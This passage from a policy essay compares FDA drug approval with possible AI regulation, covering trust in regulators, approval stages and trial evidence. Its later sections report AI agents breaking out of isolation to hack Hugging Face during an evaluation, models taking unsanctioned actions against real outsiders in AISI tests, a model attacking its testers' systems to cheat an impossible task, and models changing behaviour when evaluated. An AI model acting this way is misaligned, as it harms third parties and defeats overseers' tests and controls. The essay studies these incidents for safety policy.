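Approval also prevents harm only if the tests can detect it. Gieringer notes that 13 of 22 later animal experiments failed to reveal the birth defects that thalidomide causes. America escaped largely because Kelsey withheld approval long enough for reports to arrive from countries that had already approved the drug. If AI developers release a model everywhere on the same day, no regulator can learn from another country's experience in this way.

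## Can citizens rely on a regulator whose work they do not understand?

A patient who takes a blood-pressure pill cannot check its chemistry, and usually neither can the pharmacist who sells it. Both assume that someone competent has checked it. This can be reasonable even for people who could not follow the evidence, as long as they have some evidence about the people who checked it.

### Depending on other people's knowledge

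The philosopher John Hardwig believed that smoking causes lung cancer, although he had never seen the studies. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), he points out that he could look into any one of his beliefs but not all of them. He argues that a person has good reason to believe a claim if they have good reason to think that someone else has good reason to believe it. On this view, a patient's evidence is about the regulator rather than the pill. The patient may know, for instance, that the company had to run trials and that trained reviewers examined them.

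The main argument for this view is that the alternative is absurd. If people could only rationally believe what they had the evidence for, then the more a society knew, the less rational its members would be. People who insisted on judging everything for themselves would also end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs.

Experts also rely on work they do not understand. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a particular number in it. Likewise, nobody at the FDA has personally checked everything that a drug approval rests on. The agency's statisticians rerun a company's analysis, but they depend on inspectors to find out whether the hospital records are genuine.

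Hardwig concludes that laypeople may raise objections but should let experts decide whether the objections are any good. But he allows that a layperson can reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the answer, is lying, is covering for colleagues or is giving in to pressure. These suspicions matter less among experts, who can test a biased colleague's arguments for themselves. Patients cannot, so a regulator's independence matters even more to them than to scientists.

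### Choosing between experts

Experts sometimes disagree, as American and European regulators did over the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson could choose between rival experts and considers five kinds of evidence.

Laypeople can judge experts partly by their arguments. They often cannot tell whether a technical claim is true, but they may notice that one side answers every objection and the other does not. Goldman warns that this test is delicate because skilled debaters can seem better informed than they are. In the Aduhelm case, an outsider could at least see that Biogen explained away its failed trial only after seeing the results.

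Citizens can also consider how many other experts agree. Suppose an expert accepts true claims 80% of the time and false ones 20% of the time. The expert is four times as likely to accept a claim if it is true, so the expert's agreement should raise a listener's confidence from 50% to 80%. If a second, equally reliable expert independently agrees, confidence should rise to 94%. But if the second expert just repeats whatever the first one says, confidence should stay at 80%, no matter how many others do the same.

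Many countries had approved thalidomide while Frances Kelsey at the FDA was refusing to, so anyone judging the drug by the number of regulators who approved it would have sided against her. If those countries had mostly accepted the company's own assurances, their approvals together gave little more evidence than one opinion.

Coady, in *When experts disagree*, agrees that counting experts is often a bad idea but argues that dependent opinions sometimes add something. This has some merit, because a doctor who always follows a certain specialist may have chosen that specialist with care, and the choice is some evidence that the specialist is good.

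Goldman's third kind of evidence is what other experts think of the rivals, including the rivals' degrees and professional qualifications. This has the same weakness as counting experts, since the people who award the qualifications may share the candidates' mistakes.

Laypeople can more easily find out about interests and biases. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-funded studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Some of that gap may exist because companies prefer to fund studies of their more promising drugs. The FDA may also have a conflict of interest, since companies' fees pay for much of its reviewing. It helps that companies owe the fee even if the FDA rejects the drug, but the agency still has a reason to keep the industry content because it depends on the industry's money.

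Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence of whether to trust them. Few people can predict an eclipse, but anyone can see on the day whether the astronomers were right. Similarly, patients can learn how few FDA-approved drugs later leave the market for safety reasons.

The public sees only part of a regulator's track record, though. Some failures show up only in statistics, as with the heart attacks that Vioxx caused. The public also rarely hears about good drugs that arrived late, so judging a regulator by its visible record encourages too much caution.

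### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

People can rely on someone they do not trust. Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), gives the example of a local shop where someone has poisoned some of the food. Customers may keep shopping there because they count on the new security guards, or on the owner's wish to make money, even though they no longer trust the shop. In Baier's account, to trust people is to depend on their good will, and so to accept that they could do harm while not expecting them to.

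Drug law lets patients manage with very little trust in drug companies. They can doubt Merck's goodwill as long as they believe it fears the FDA and the courts. But they have to trust the regulator instead, and it has a lot of discretion, as the approval of Aduhelm showed.

Baier judges whether a relationship of trust is decent by asking whether it would survive if each side knew what the other was relying on. A company fails this test if it relies on patients not hearing about a bad trial. A regulator passes if the public relies on its reviewers' professional pride, because the reviewers would probably be glad to know it. Baier allows for exceptions, such as police work, which depends partly on fear, and national security, where some secrecy is proper. She also worries that her test covers only two parties at a time, while a patient depends on a network of them.

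Onora O'Neill, another philosopher, thinks public debate is often wrong to treat a loss of trust as the problem to solve. In a lecture on auditing, Gresham College's *What makes a Good Auditor?*, she complains that people talk endlessly about trust and far less about trustworthiness. More trust is good only if the person or institution deserves it, so accountability should help people judge when to trust and when to refuse.

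O'Neill (2002), in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, her BBC Reith Lectures, also doubts that polls measure trust. People who tell pollsters they distrust drug companies mostly keep taking the companies' medicines, although they could refuse. She admits that when people have no choice, their actions are poor evidence either way. This is a serious limit for AI, because a job applicant whose application goes through an employer's software has not shown any trust in it by applying.

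O'Neill also warns about targets. Nobody can guarantee good conduct, because every checker would need to be checked too. Governments have tried to get round this by measuring performance, and institutions have responded by improving whatever is measured. Hospitals that had to shorten their waiting lists, for example, had a reason to favour quick procedures over urgent ones. Her examples are British, but the FDA's review deadlines may have had a similar effect, since safety problems were more common in drugs it approved just before a deadline.

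### How approval can create a market

When people rely on a regulator, it changes what they buy. *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence* (Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff, 2009) argues that approval can increase the use of a product even if it does not make the product safer, because buyers are less uncertain about what they are getting. Carpenter later co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*, which defines approval regulation the same way.

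The first half of their mathematical model has one company and one regulator. Nobody knows exactly how good the product is, though the company has some private evidence. The company can run up to two tests before it applies for approval, and the results are public. The company gains from selling almost any product, while the regulator wants only products above a certain quality.

Suppose the company's private evidence is 3 successes in 10 trials, or 30%, and the regulator requires 32%. Without a regulator, the company would start selling at once, since another test would cost money and would not improve the product. With a regulator, it has to test. A success would raise the total to 4 in 11, or 36%, which meets the requirement, while a failure would lower it to 3 in 11, or 27%. But a weaker company that started with 2 successes in 10 would reach only 27% after one success. The regulator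 cannot tell which company it is dealing with, so it may insist on a second test.

In the model, neither side values information for its own sake. They disagree only about how good a product has to be, but that disagreement produces test results that would not otherwise exist. Carpenter and his co-authors complain that cost-benefit studies, including Peltzman's, leave out the confidence these results create.

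The second half is about consumers, who try products, learn from experience and switch when something else seems better. In the model, they switch sooner to a product that has been through approval than to an equally good one that has not, even if the unapproved one looks slightly better at first. This half is less convincing, because in many models of learning by trial and error, uncertainty makes an untried product more attractive, since the buyer can keep it if it turns out well and drop it if it doesn't. The opposite result here seems to depend on assuming that dropping a product leaves the buyer worse off. That is realistic for a drug that might damage the liver, but less so for a chatbot.

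Some evidence supports the general idea. Carpenter and colleagues cite a 2003 study by the economist Marc Law, which found that Americans ate more of certain foods in states that regulated them. But this is a correlation, and those states did not run a full approval system.

The model also assumes that the company cannot bias the tests, and that buyers see the results and believe the regulator. If buyers think the regulator is incompetent or colluding with companies, most of the extra confidence disappears, although the regulator can still keep some bad products off the market.

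### Does anyone need to know how the product works?

Regulators themselves often do not know how a drug works. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London used this fact to argue against the common demand that medical AI be able to explain its decisions. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and researchers are still unsure why lithium steadies moods. Doctors use such drugs because experience and trials have shown that they work.

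London added that plausible explanations can be dangerous because they make people feel they can do without trials. The drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats but killed patients are an example. He therefore wanted regulators to ask for evidence that an AI system is accurate and reliable at a specific task, and to limit its use to that task.

This is a strong argument for narrow tools, such as a program that looks for tumours in scans. But opacity can hide a flaw that ordinary accuracy tests would miss. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described a model that had learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were *less* likely to die. The records showed this because hospitals had given those patients intensive care. Using the model to decide whom to send home would have put them in danger. The researchers caught the problem because they could read the rules that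 one of their models had learned. London could reply that a trial of the model's use in real decisions would also have exposed the flaw, and it might have, but some of the patients in the trial could have died.

Trial results also go out of date sooner for AI than for drugs. A pill approved in 2010 contains the same molecule today, while a developer may update a model every few weeks. A drug also cannot detect that it is in a trial, but *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) notes that recent AI models can detect when someone is evaluating them and change their behaviour. A good test result is then weaker evidence of how the model will behave in use, which makes knowing something about how it works more valuable.

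Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026), in *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*, argue that good average accuracy can conceal rare but very harmful errors. They cite research showing that patients and doctors trust confident answers too much. They suggest that a medical AI should at first only flag possible problems. It would be allowed to make recommendations, and later to take a few limited actions, only as evidence of its reliability built up. All three list a health company as an affiliation, and their proposal is untested. Still, it applies staged testing to what a system may do, which seems useful for products whose workings nobody fully understands.

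### Visible institutions or personal explanations?

*The Sanction of Authority* (Bran Knowles and John Richards, 2021) argues that public trust in AI depends largely on whether anyone seems to be in control of it. Most people form a general view of AI rather than assessing systems one at a time, just as airline passengers do not inspect the plane. On this account, the many companies and researchers who have tried to win the public's trust by explaining individual systems to their users have misunderstood how that trust works.

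Knowles and Richards concluded that the public needs regulation that visibly works, with clear rules and the means to enforce them. Developers would still have to document their systems in detail, but outside auditors would check this documentation, and most citizens would neither read it nor need to.

This fits Hardwig's account of depending on others, and is probably right about how most people behave. The danger is that an institution can look effective when it isn't. The hospitals O'Neill describes met their targets, and an AI regulator could publish large numbers of inspections without finding much.

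A good institution also does not help a person whose own case has gone wrong. Rost discusses COMPAS, a program that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its maker keeps the method secret, so defendants cannot inspect the program that may affect their sentence. They need an explanation they can challenge, even if the program is reliable on average.

Hardwig also noted that a chain of people relying on one another has to end with somebody who has the evidence. For drugs, the trials supply that evidence. Rost doubts that the chain always ends this way for the most capable AI models, because overseers may be unable to evaluate a system more capable than they are, even with full access to it. Rost offers this as a hypothesis and admits that the weakest oversight in the comparison, voluntary commitments by AI companies, may be weak simply because companies designed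 it that way. But if even the developers do not know whether a model is safe, no regulator can pass that knowledge on to the public.

### When is reliance warranted?

*Warranted reliance* means depending on a product or institution for reasons that track whether it deserves to be relied on. A useful test is whether citizens would find out if the regulator got worse, and then rely on it less. If they would carry on exactly as before, any success they have had in relying on it has been luck. The arguments above suggest five conditions for warranted reliance.

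| Condition | Why it is needed | What an outsider can look at |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Someone in the chain must be able to judge the evidence | Staffing, expertise, and how past decisions turned out |
| Independence | Laypeople cannot spot a biased argument by reading it | Who pays the regulator, who can dismiss its officials, and who overrules its reviewers |
| Published reasons | Other experts can find mistakes that the public would miss | Whether reviews and test results are public |
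| A record of refusals and corrections | Approval means nothing if every product gets it | Rejections, withdrawals and admitted mistakes |
| Routes of appeal | A regulator that is usually right can still be wrong in a particular case | Who can challenge a decision, and whether challenges ever succeed |

Goldman's reasoning about experts who merely repeat each other implies that a regulator must refuse some applications. If it approves every one, a bad product is as likely to be approved as a good one, so buyers cannot use approval to tell them apart.

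The conditions can conflict. A regulator that politicians cannot interfere with is more independent but harder to correct. Publishing test results can help attackers if the tests concern hacking or weapons, which is one argument for keeping the US government's tests of AI models secret. Baier's exception for national security partly supports that argument, but secrecy leaves the public with little way to tell a careful test from a careless one. Private auditors may not be independent either if the developers choose and pay them.

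### Does the FDA still meet the conditions?

The FDA's competence is harder to be sure of than it was two years ago. In spring 2025 the health department announced that it would cut about 3,500 jobs at the agency, though it later called some people back. It said the cuts would not affect drug reviewers or inspectors, but both depend on support staff. At least four people led the agency's drug centre in 2025, and the agency itself has had temporary leadership in 2026. This does not prove that its decisions have become worse, but any mistakes may take years to show.

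The FDA's independence is in more doubt. Peter Marks, who ran its centre responsible for vaccines, left under pressure in March 2025 and accused the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., of wanting officials to confirm misinformation. The health department replied that Marks had no place at the FDA if he would not support the department's plans for restoring science.

In July 2025, the FDA asked the drug company Sarepta to stop shipping Elevidys, a gene therapy for a muscle-wasting disease, after several patients died. The company first refused, then gave way. Ten days after the request, the agency said shipments could resume for patients who could still walk. The next day Vinay Prasad, the official in charge, left after attacks from political activists. He was back within two weeks. A layperson cannot tell which of these decisions was scientifically right, but the order of events is the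 kind of reason for suspicion that Hardwig thought could justify refusing to defer.

The FDA now publishes more of the reasons for its decisions. It used to keep most of its rejection letters to drug companies confidential, and an earlier study by FDA staff found that the companies' own announcements left out 85% of the agency's concerns about safety and effectiveness. In July 2025 the agency published more than 200 of the letters, for drugs it had later approved. It then released others for drugs it had not approved. Publishing the letters also makes the agency's record of refusals easier to see.

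The routes of appeal favour companies. A company can dispute a refusal within the agency, and its right to a hearing can delay the withdrawal of an approval, as happened with the drug Makena. Patients and doctors can file petitions but often cannot sue. In 2024 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge by doctors to the FDA's looser rules for the abortion pill mifepristone because the rules had not injured them.

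Rost gives the FDA's oversight of AI medical devices the top rating, "strong", for accountability, and the second-highest, "adequate", for whether its decisions rest on reasons the public could accept. These ratings are one author's judgements. The accountability rating is based on published decision summaries, public committees and powers such as recall. Those arrangements are still in place, but how well they work depends on the people who run them.

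Public trust in the FDA fell before the staff cuts and dismissals. In January 2025, before the new administration took office, 53% of Americans told the health research group KFF that they trusted the FDA at least a fair amount to make the right recommendations, down from 65% in June 2023. In another KFF poll in 2025, only about a third had at least some confidence that federal health agencies would act without outside interference.

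O'Neill would point out that most of these people still take their prescriptions. That may be reasonable, because the FDA approved most of the medicines in an ordinary pharmacy years ago, and millions of people have used them since. Someone who doubts the present agency has more reason to be wary of a drug it approved last month.

A new AI regulator would have no such record of past decisions. An April 2025 Pew Research Center report found that 62% of American adults had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence that companies would develop it responsibly. O'Neill's caution about polls applies here too, but without a track record to judge, the public has so far had little reason to answer differently.

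## What would be approved, and at which stages of an AI system's life?

A drug regulator approves one molecule for a stated use, and the pill in the pharmacy contains the same molecule that patients took in the trials. An AI regulator would have no such fixed product to approve, because the developer can retrain a model after the tests, and a customer can fine-tune it or connect it to tools, such as a web browser, that give it new abilities. People will also use it for purposes the developer never listed.

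Suppose a software company rents a general-purpose model from a large developer, builds a program on it that summarises patient records, and sells the program to a hospital. A regulator could approve the model, the program, the hospital's use of the program, or the developer.

Approving the model means one check for everything built on it. It also covers misuse, since criminals who want help with hacking won't apply for approval of that use. But it provides little evidence about whether a particular product's summaries are accurate.

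Approving the program lets the regulator test all of it together, including any filters the software company has added. However, the software company may not know how the developer trained the model, and the test results may stop applying when the developer updates the model.

Approving the use is closest to drug law. The regulator can choose an endpoint, such as how often a summary leaves out an allergy, and test the program with the doctors who will rely on it. But a general-purpose model has thousands of uses, so the regulator would have to pick the few that matter most.

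Approving the developer is more like food law. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed plan for regulating frontier models, cites a 2023 proposal by Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley that would require developers to hold a licence. To keep it, they would have to maintain programmes for risk management, testing and incident reporting. Licensing the developer suits a product that changes every few weeks, but a careful company can still make a dangerous model, just as a clean factory can use a harmful ingredient.

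### Where the drug model fits badly

Carpenter and Ezell examine how far the conditions that make drug approval work also hold for frontier AI. They find problems with what to regulate, what the regulator can see and what it can enforce.

There is no agreed measure of how risky a model is, so any legal definition will probably catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. It is also unclear how much a model must change before it counts as new. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that a model nearly identical to an existing one might not need a fresh approval. Medical devices show how such an exemption can go wrong. The FDA clears many devices because they resemble one already on sale. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) describes the resulting "predicate creep", in which each generation differs a little from the last until the newest differs greatly from what the agency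 originally approved.

Having many versions also makes evidence harder to combine. Suppose 3,000 clinics use a model for a year and none has a serious failure. If they all use the same version, the 3/*n* rule excludes failure rates above about 1 in 1,000 clinics a year. If they use ten versions, with 300 clinics on each, it excludes only rates above about 1 in 100 for any one version.

The company that offers an AI product to the public often did not make the model. It can change the risks by adding or removing safeguards, but it may lack the information and expertise to test the model properly. Doctors, insurers and courts also help drug regulators by limiting how people use an approved drug, while AI has few equivalents so far.

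Even with full access to a model, a regulator would not always know what to look for. Drug reviewers can usually list the likely harms and estimate the probability of each. For AI, people can name some harms but cannot estimate their probability, which economists call Knightian uncertainty, and there may be other harms that nobody has imagined. Tests tend to cover the dangers that people have already thought of. Carpenter and Ezell point out that financial stress tests before the 2008 crisis did not include a large enough fall in house prices.

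Developers also have reasons to withhold information, and governments have few people to inspect them, whereas American government agencies employed over 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. Even the FDA struggles to make companies finish their tests. Companies owed 85 follow-up studies on drugs approved in 2008 and had completed only 26 of them five years later.

Finally, a developer might train a model in secret or move to a country with looser rules. Large training runs use so much computing power that data centre owners could notice and report them, but this check will weaken if training needs less of it. Because a model's harm can cross borders, Carpenter and Ezell think common minimum rules matter more for AI than for drugs. They add that competition between countries does not always weaken regulation. Europe, for example, once had looser drug rules than the United States but moved towards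 the American ones.

They leave open the possibility of approval. In their view the biggest obstacles are enforcement and the lack of well-established warning signs of catastrophe, and both could shrink. If frontier models remain so expensive that only a few companies can make them, those companies will be easier for a regulator to watch. The regulator could also start with registration and incident reports and learn from them, much as American drug law started with labeling rules in 1906 and reached full approval only in 1962.

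Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that a catastrophe could happen under this plan before the regulator has learned enough. The history of drug law is not very reassuring, because Congress passed both of the later laws after disasters.

### One approval or two?

Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop, who wrote *Safe before sale*, are less willing to wait. Stein told Tech Policy Press in December 2023 that the FDA's system had taken a hundred years to build and that "we don't have a hundred years for AI". He and Dunlop interviewed 20 experts and compared foundation models (general-purpose models that other products can build on) with the FDA's highest-risk class of medical devices.

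The Ada Lovelace Institute proposes two approvals. A regulator would approve the model before its wide release, using evidence from both the developer and outside auditors. Existing agencies would then approve high-risk uses in their own fields. The FDA does something similar with off-the-shelf software, which may need further approval when it becomes part of a high-risk medical device. Under this plan, an energy company that built a control system on an approved model would still need its own regulator's permission, but would have much less to prove.

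The first approval is meant to catch dangers in a model before they spread to the products built on it. For example, general training in programming may enable a model to write code for stealing passwords, and dozens of products may have inherited that ability by the time anyone notices criminals using it. The second approval covers risks that appear only in a particular setting, such as a busy hospital.

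AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) is doubtful about the first of these approvals. It finds that the FDA's approach fits best with applications, where someone can check whether a product is safe and effective. Applying it to the underlying model may be intractable, because nobody can list all the possible harms in advance. Doing so would at least require clear documentation, including of the training data. The report also suggests borrowing from financial regulation, which deals with failures that spread through a system. The institute takes no position on whether the United States needs a new AI agency.

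AI Now's best argument is that developers of general-purpose models seldom claim a benefit specific enough to test. A drug regulator can weigh side effects against a benefit that the company has claimed and tested, but a regulator of these models would have harms to count and nothing definite to weigh them against. The maker of the hospital program does make a testable claim. AI Now also suspects that testing for effectiveness would threaten the existence of some AI products, because researchers often fail to reproduce published results in machine learning.

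This is a good reason to require approval for important applications, but a weaker reason to exempt the models themselves from approval. A regulator that reviewed only applications would have no authority over someone who used a model directly to break into computer networks.

Regulators could approve models on safety alone, as the FDA does with food additives, and approve applications by weighing their benefits against their harms, as it does with drugs. The test for models would have to be limited to a short list of severe dangers, because no general-purpose model could show a reasonable certainty of no harm across all its uses.

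The Ada Lovelace Institute accepts that there are no agreed standards yet for a safe model. It would therefore set up the approval stage first, require mainly disclosure and exploratory tests, and fix firm thresholds later. This gives the regulator early practice. But a regulator with vague requirements may approve everything, so that the public learns nothing from its approval, or may refuse models for reasons that developers could not have foreseen.

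### Permission before training

*Certified Safe* would require permission much earlier, before a company trains a large model. The plan is based mainly on the way the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new aircraft designs, and it would create a new agency inside the US Department of Energy. It covers any model that a company plans to train with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The agency would approve only the model itself, and other rules would cover the products built on it.

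To get permission to train, the company describes the model, its data and where it expects people to use it. It gives a timetable, explains its safety measures and shows that its data centre can resist theft. It must also forecast how capable the model will be at set points during training. For large projects, a board of officials and outside experts reviews this information and can refuse permission.

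The forecasts are the most original part of the plan. Developers save copies of a model during training and can test each one. If a copy performs outside the forecast range, the company must revise its later forecasts. If the model is becoming much more capable than expected, the agency can demand tighter security or stop the run. It might do so if a model matched the best existing ones only a third of the way through training. Companies have a reason to forecast accurately, because they have to pay for unnecessary security if they forecast too high and risk a pause if they forecast too low.

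During the months of training, the agency and the company agree on what the finished model must achieve and how to test for it. The company then runs the tests, and the agency decides whether and where the company may deploy the model. Use by the company's own staff counts as deployment, though the requirements may differ. For instance, a model that only trusted employees use might face fewer tests for bias.

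The procedure is thorough, but the plan does not set out the requirements. According to a footnote, a sufficient list would probably be longer than the whole report. Aircraft rules show how precise such a list can be. Emergency lights, for instance, must work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. The FAA also adds special conditions for unusual designs, including 32 for the Airbus A380. Engineers can write rules like these because they understand how aircraft fail. AI developers understand much less about how their systems fail, and what their tests can show is a separate open question.

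*Certified Safe* also makes the FAA's record look better than it is. It reports only two deaths in American commercial aviation from 2010 to the time of writing in 2024. That figure excludes two crashes abroad that killed 346 people, both involving the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA had certified. Aircraft regulators, too, have trouble deciding when a modified product is a new one. The Ada Lovelace Institute cites the 737 MAX in warning that manufacturers sometimes underreport changes to avoid costs such as retraining pilots.

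The threshold of 10²⁶ operations quickly became outdated. In August 2024, no existing model had used that much computation in training. *Certified Safe* says that training computation has grown more than fourfold a year, and at that rate the largest models would use about 16 times as much after two years. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more models. It can also miss capable small ones. The best model of 2021 had 280 billion parameters, and by late 2023 a model with 7 billion had outperformed it. AI Now adds that a model's danger depends on where people use it as well as on its size.

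Carpenter and Ezell give one reason to think that models pose enough danger before release to justify a permit for training. A thief can copy an unreleased model and use it, whereas a failed drug can sit on a shelf without hurting anyone. They leave open whether large training runs, later modifications or big data centres should need approval. Carpenter's thinking seems to have moved towards covering stages before release during 2024. In January, *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter, 2024) defined approval regulation as requiring experiments before a product is marketed. The version written with Ezell later that year requires tests before "subsequent activities", of which release is only one example.

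The Ada Lovelace Institute asks developers only to notify the regulator of large training runs. This is much less burdensome than a permit, and officials would at least know which models to expect. *Certified Safe* itself accepts that a regime might begin by requiring approval before release, and later add a requirement for permission to train as models become more tempting to steal.

All four proposals appeared between December 2023 and August 2024, well before the models of 2026. *Certified Safe* assumes that a company releases a new generation of models every year or two, after one long training run and a period of testing. But a developer may now update a model every few weeks. If each update needed the full procedure, most would be out of date before the agency finished reviewing them.

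### Drug phases and AI stages

The table matches the stages of an AI system's life to the closest stages for a drug. It includes the three proposals that favour particular controls at particular stages.

| AI stage | Closest drug stage | Where the match fails | Proposed control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Laboratory and animal work | A thief can copy an unreleased model and use it at once | *Certified Safe*: permission; Ada Lovelace Institute: notice |
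| Use inside the company | Phase I | Few people use the model, but its work can affect outsiders and later models | *Certified Safe*: permission |
| Limited release | Phases II and III | Early users are rarely typical, and there is often no comparison group | Ada Lovelace Institute: supervised trials before approval |
| General release | Approval and sale | The model has no single stated use | *Certified Safe*: approval of the model; Ada Lovelace Institute: approval of the model and of high-risk uses; AI Now Institute: best fit for applications |
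| Later changes | A new formula or a new use | Changes are frequent, and customers make some of them | Ada Lovelace Institute: changes declared in advance, with new checks for significant ones |

Use inside the company is the loosest match to its counterpart in drug testing, Phase I. Phase I trials limit harm by keeping the group small, but limiting the number of people who use an AI model does not necessarily limit the harm. A few engineers could set a model to work on thousands of tasks at once, including the design of its successor.

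Limited release is closer to a drug trial, and developers already release some models to selected users first. But a release is a useful trial only if someone decides beforehand what to measure and what result would stop it. Companies also tend to choose skilled, friendly early users, which is like testing a new drug on the healthiest patients.

The best stage for a check depends on the danger. For the unreliable products that worried Gary Marcus, a check is most useful on the application, before many people rely on it. For the break-ins that worried Kevin Hassett, a check is most useful on the model before general release, especially if the model is open-weight. Geoffrey Hinton feared that AI could speed up the building of better AI. That can happen entirely inside a company, so only a check on training or internal use would come early enough.

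### Should the tests themselves need permission?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves using software tools) broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that hundreds of agents had joined the attack and that they had communicated with one another even though they were supposed to be isolated. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot".

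Approval before release could not have prevented this harm, because it occurred during the kind of test that produces the evidence for approval. Drug law has long addressed the same problem by letting the FDA or an ethics board stop a human trial before the first dose. The case for an outside check is in one way stronger for AI, because Hugging Face, unlike volunteers in a drug trial, had not agreed to take a risk.

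Of the four proposals, *Certified Safe* comes closest to dealing with this. It notes that early testing can be dangerous, and it would require safety measures before training begins, with a margin in case the model is more capable than expected. The Ada Lovelace Institute's supervised trials would also involve a regulator in testing, but only as a model approaches release.

The main objection is that developers test their models constantly, often many times during a single training run. If every test needed a permit, they would probably run fewer tests and discover fewer dangers.

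A better rule would have the agency approve the testing facility and its safeguards, and leave the individual tests to the developer. A drug company can run a series of trials under one application, and *Certified Safe* would let the agency certify a data centre in advance for models up to a certain level of risk. A similar permit could cover a testing facility. The agency could require it only for tests in which capable agents attempt something dangerous, such as hacking, so that routine accuracy checks could go ahead without it.

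Inspectors would have to try to break the facility's isolation themselves rather than rely on the developer's description of its safeguards, since the OpenAI agents were isolated only on paper. The facility would also need a safeguard that, like the valve in a dairy, works without waiting for an inspector and cuts off an agent at once if it reaches a computer outside the test.

Without such a rule, the law applies mainly after harm has occurred. According to the Los Angeles Times, California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The lawsuit may make developers more careful, but the state now has to prove its case in court. If a permit had been required, OpenAI would have had to show before the test began that its safeguards worked.

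## What evidence could show that an AI system is safe enough?

Counting failures can show that an AI system is safe enough if the harm is fairly common, easy to recognise and unlikely to happen everywhere at once. This method suits a program that summarises patient records and occasionally leaves out an allergy. For rare or deliberate harms, such as an agent breaking into a company's network, no single test provides evidence as strong as a pivotal trial provides for a drug, so the argument for safety has to combine several weaker kinds of evidence.

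### The parts of a drug trial

The *population* of a trial is the group of patients it enrols, who should resemble the people who will take the drug. The closest equivalent for AI is a sample of the tasks users will set. A developer can draw one from past use, but new abilities bring new uses, and attackers set tasks that ordinary users never would. Even narrow tools can fail in a new population. *RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) cites a well-performing model for predicting heavy bleeding after childbirth. When tested on 87,662 deliveries elsewhere, the model ranked a woman who bled heavily above one who didn't just 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Refitting it to local data raised this to 75%.

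The *dose* of an AI system includes how long it works, how many copies run, and which tools and passwords it has. Toxicologists can divide a safe dose by 100 because a smaller dose usually does less harm. No similar rule exists for AI, since an agent may be harmless until someone connects it to the internet.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, gave agents internet access during a hacking test in July 2026 to match the tools of a real attacker. In 9 of 43 runs, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. By October it had resumed most of its testing, with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment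 for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). These changes protect outsiders, but they may also mean that agents are tested with less internet access than attackers will give them, like a drug tested at a lower dose than patients will take.

Researchers can answer some questions with a *comparison group*, for example by randomly giving some people a model and others only a search engine. This works badly for measuring harm to outsiders, because the victim of a hacker who uses the model is in neither group.

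The *endpoint* should be fixed in advance. Anthropic concluded from its latest tests of biological risk that Mythos 5.2 was somewhat more capable than earlier models but had not reached the company's next threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with that conclusion but wanted to know what score would have crossed the threshold. Without knowing that score, outsiders can't tell whether the company applied its standard or adjusted it.

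Cheating can also spoil an endpoint. When AISI accidentally gave one model an impossible hacking task, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. AISI uses software to detect such cheating, but treats the software's counts as minimums because it may miss some cases.

### Three million clean tasks

To show that an agent does serious harm less than once in a million tasks, a developer would need, by the 3/*n* rule, about 3 million independent tasks with no serious harm.

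| Harm rate to rule out | Clean, independent tasks needed | Harms a day at that rate, with 100 million tasks a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 100 |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 1 |

Even a product that passed the one-in-a-million test could do serious harm 100 times a day. Whether that is acceptable depends on how bad the harm is and how often people doing the same work cause it.

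Running 3 million tasks is feasible. At 100 million tasks a day, users would run that many in the first 43 minutes. Checking them is harder. One person spending five minutes on each task would need about 125 working years, so software has to do most of the checking. If the software spots only 80% of serious harms, the developer needs 3.75 million tasks without an alarm.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 481 million records of its models' work. An automatic first pass picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found four cases in which a model had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems.

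That is about 1 in 120 million, but most of the records showed no sign of internet access. An earlier search covered about 141,000 records of hacking tests in which the models might have had internet access, and found three of the four cases, or about 1 in 47,000. In AISI's test of Mythos 5, about 1 run in 5 affected outsiders. These figures cover different models and somewhat different harms, but they show how much a harm rate depends on the tasks counted.

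### Why the tasks may not be independent

The 3/*n* rule assumes that each task is a separate chance for something to go wrong. This is reasonable for most drug trials, since one patient's liver failure does not cause another's. But every copy of an AI model has the same parameters, so a prompt that triggers a fault in one copy will probably trigger it in the others. Agents can also influence one another, as they did in the attack on Hugging Face.

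Suppose the 3 million tasks are 3,000 different jobs, each repeated 1,000 times with small changes in wording. If all the versions of a job succeed or fail together, the developer has only 3,000 independent results. Those results can rule out only faults that affect more than 1 job in 1,000, a claim a thousand times weaker than the one the developer wanted to make.

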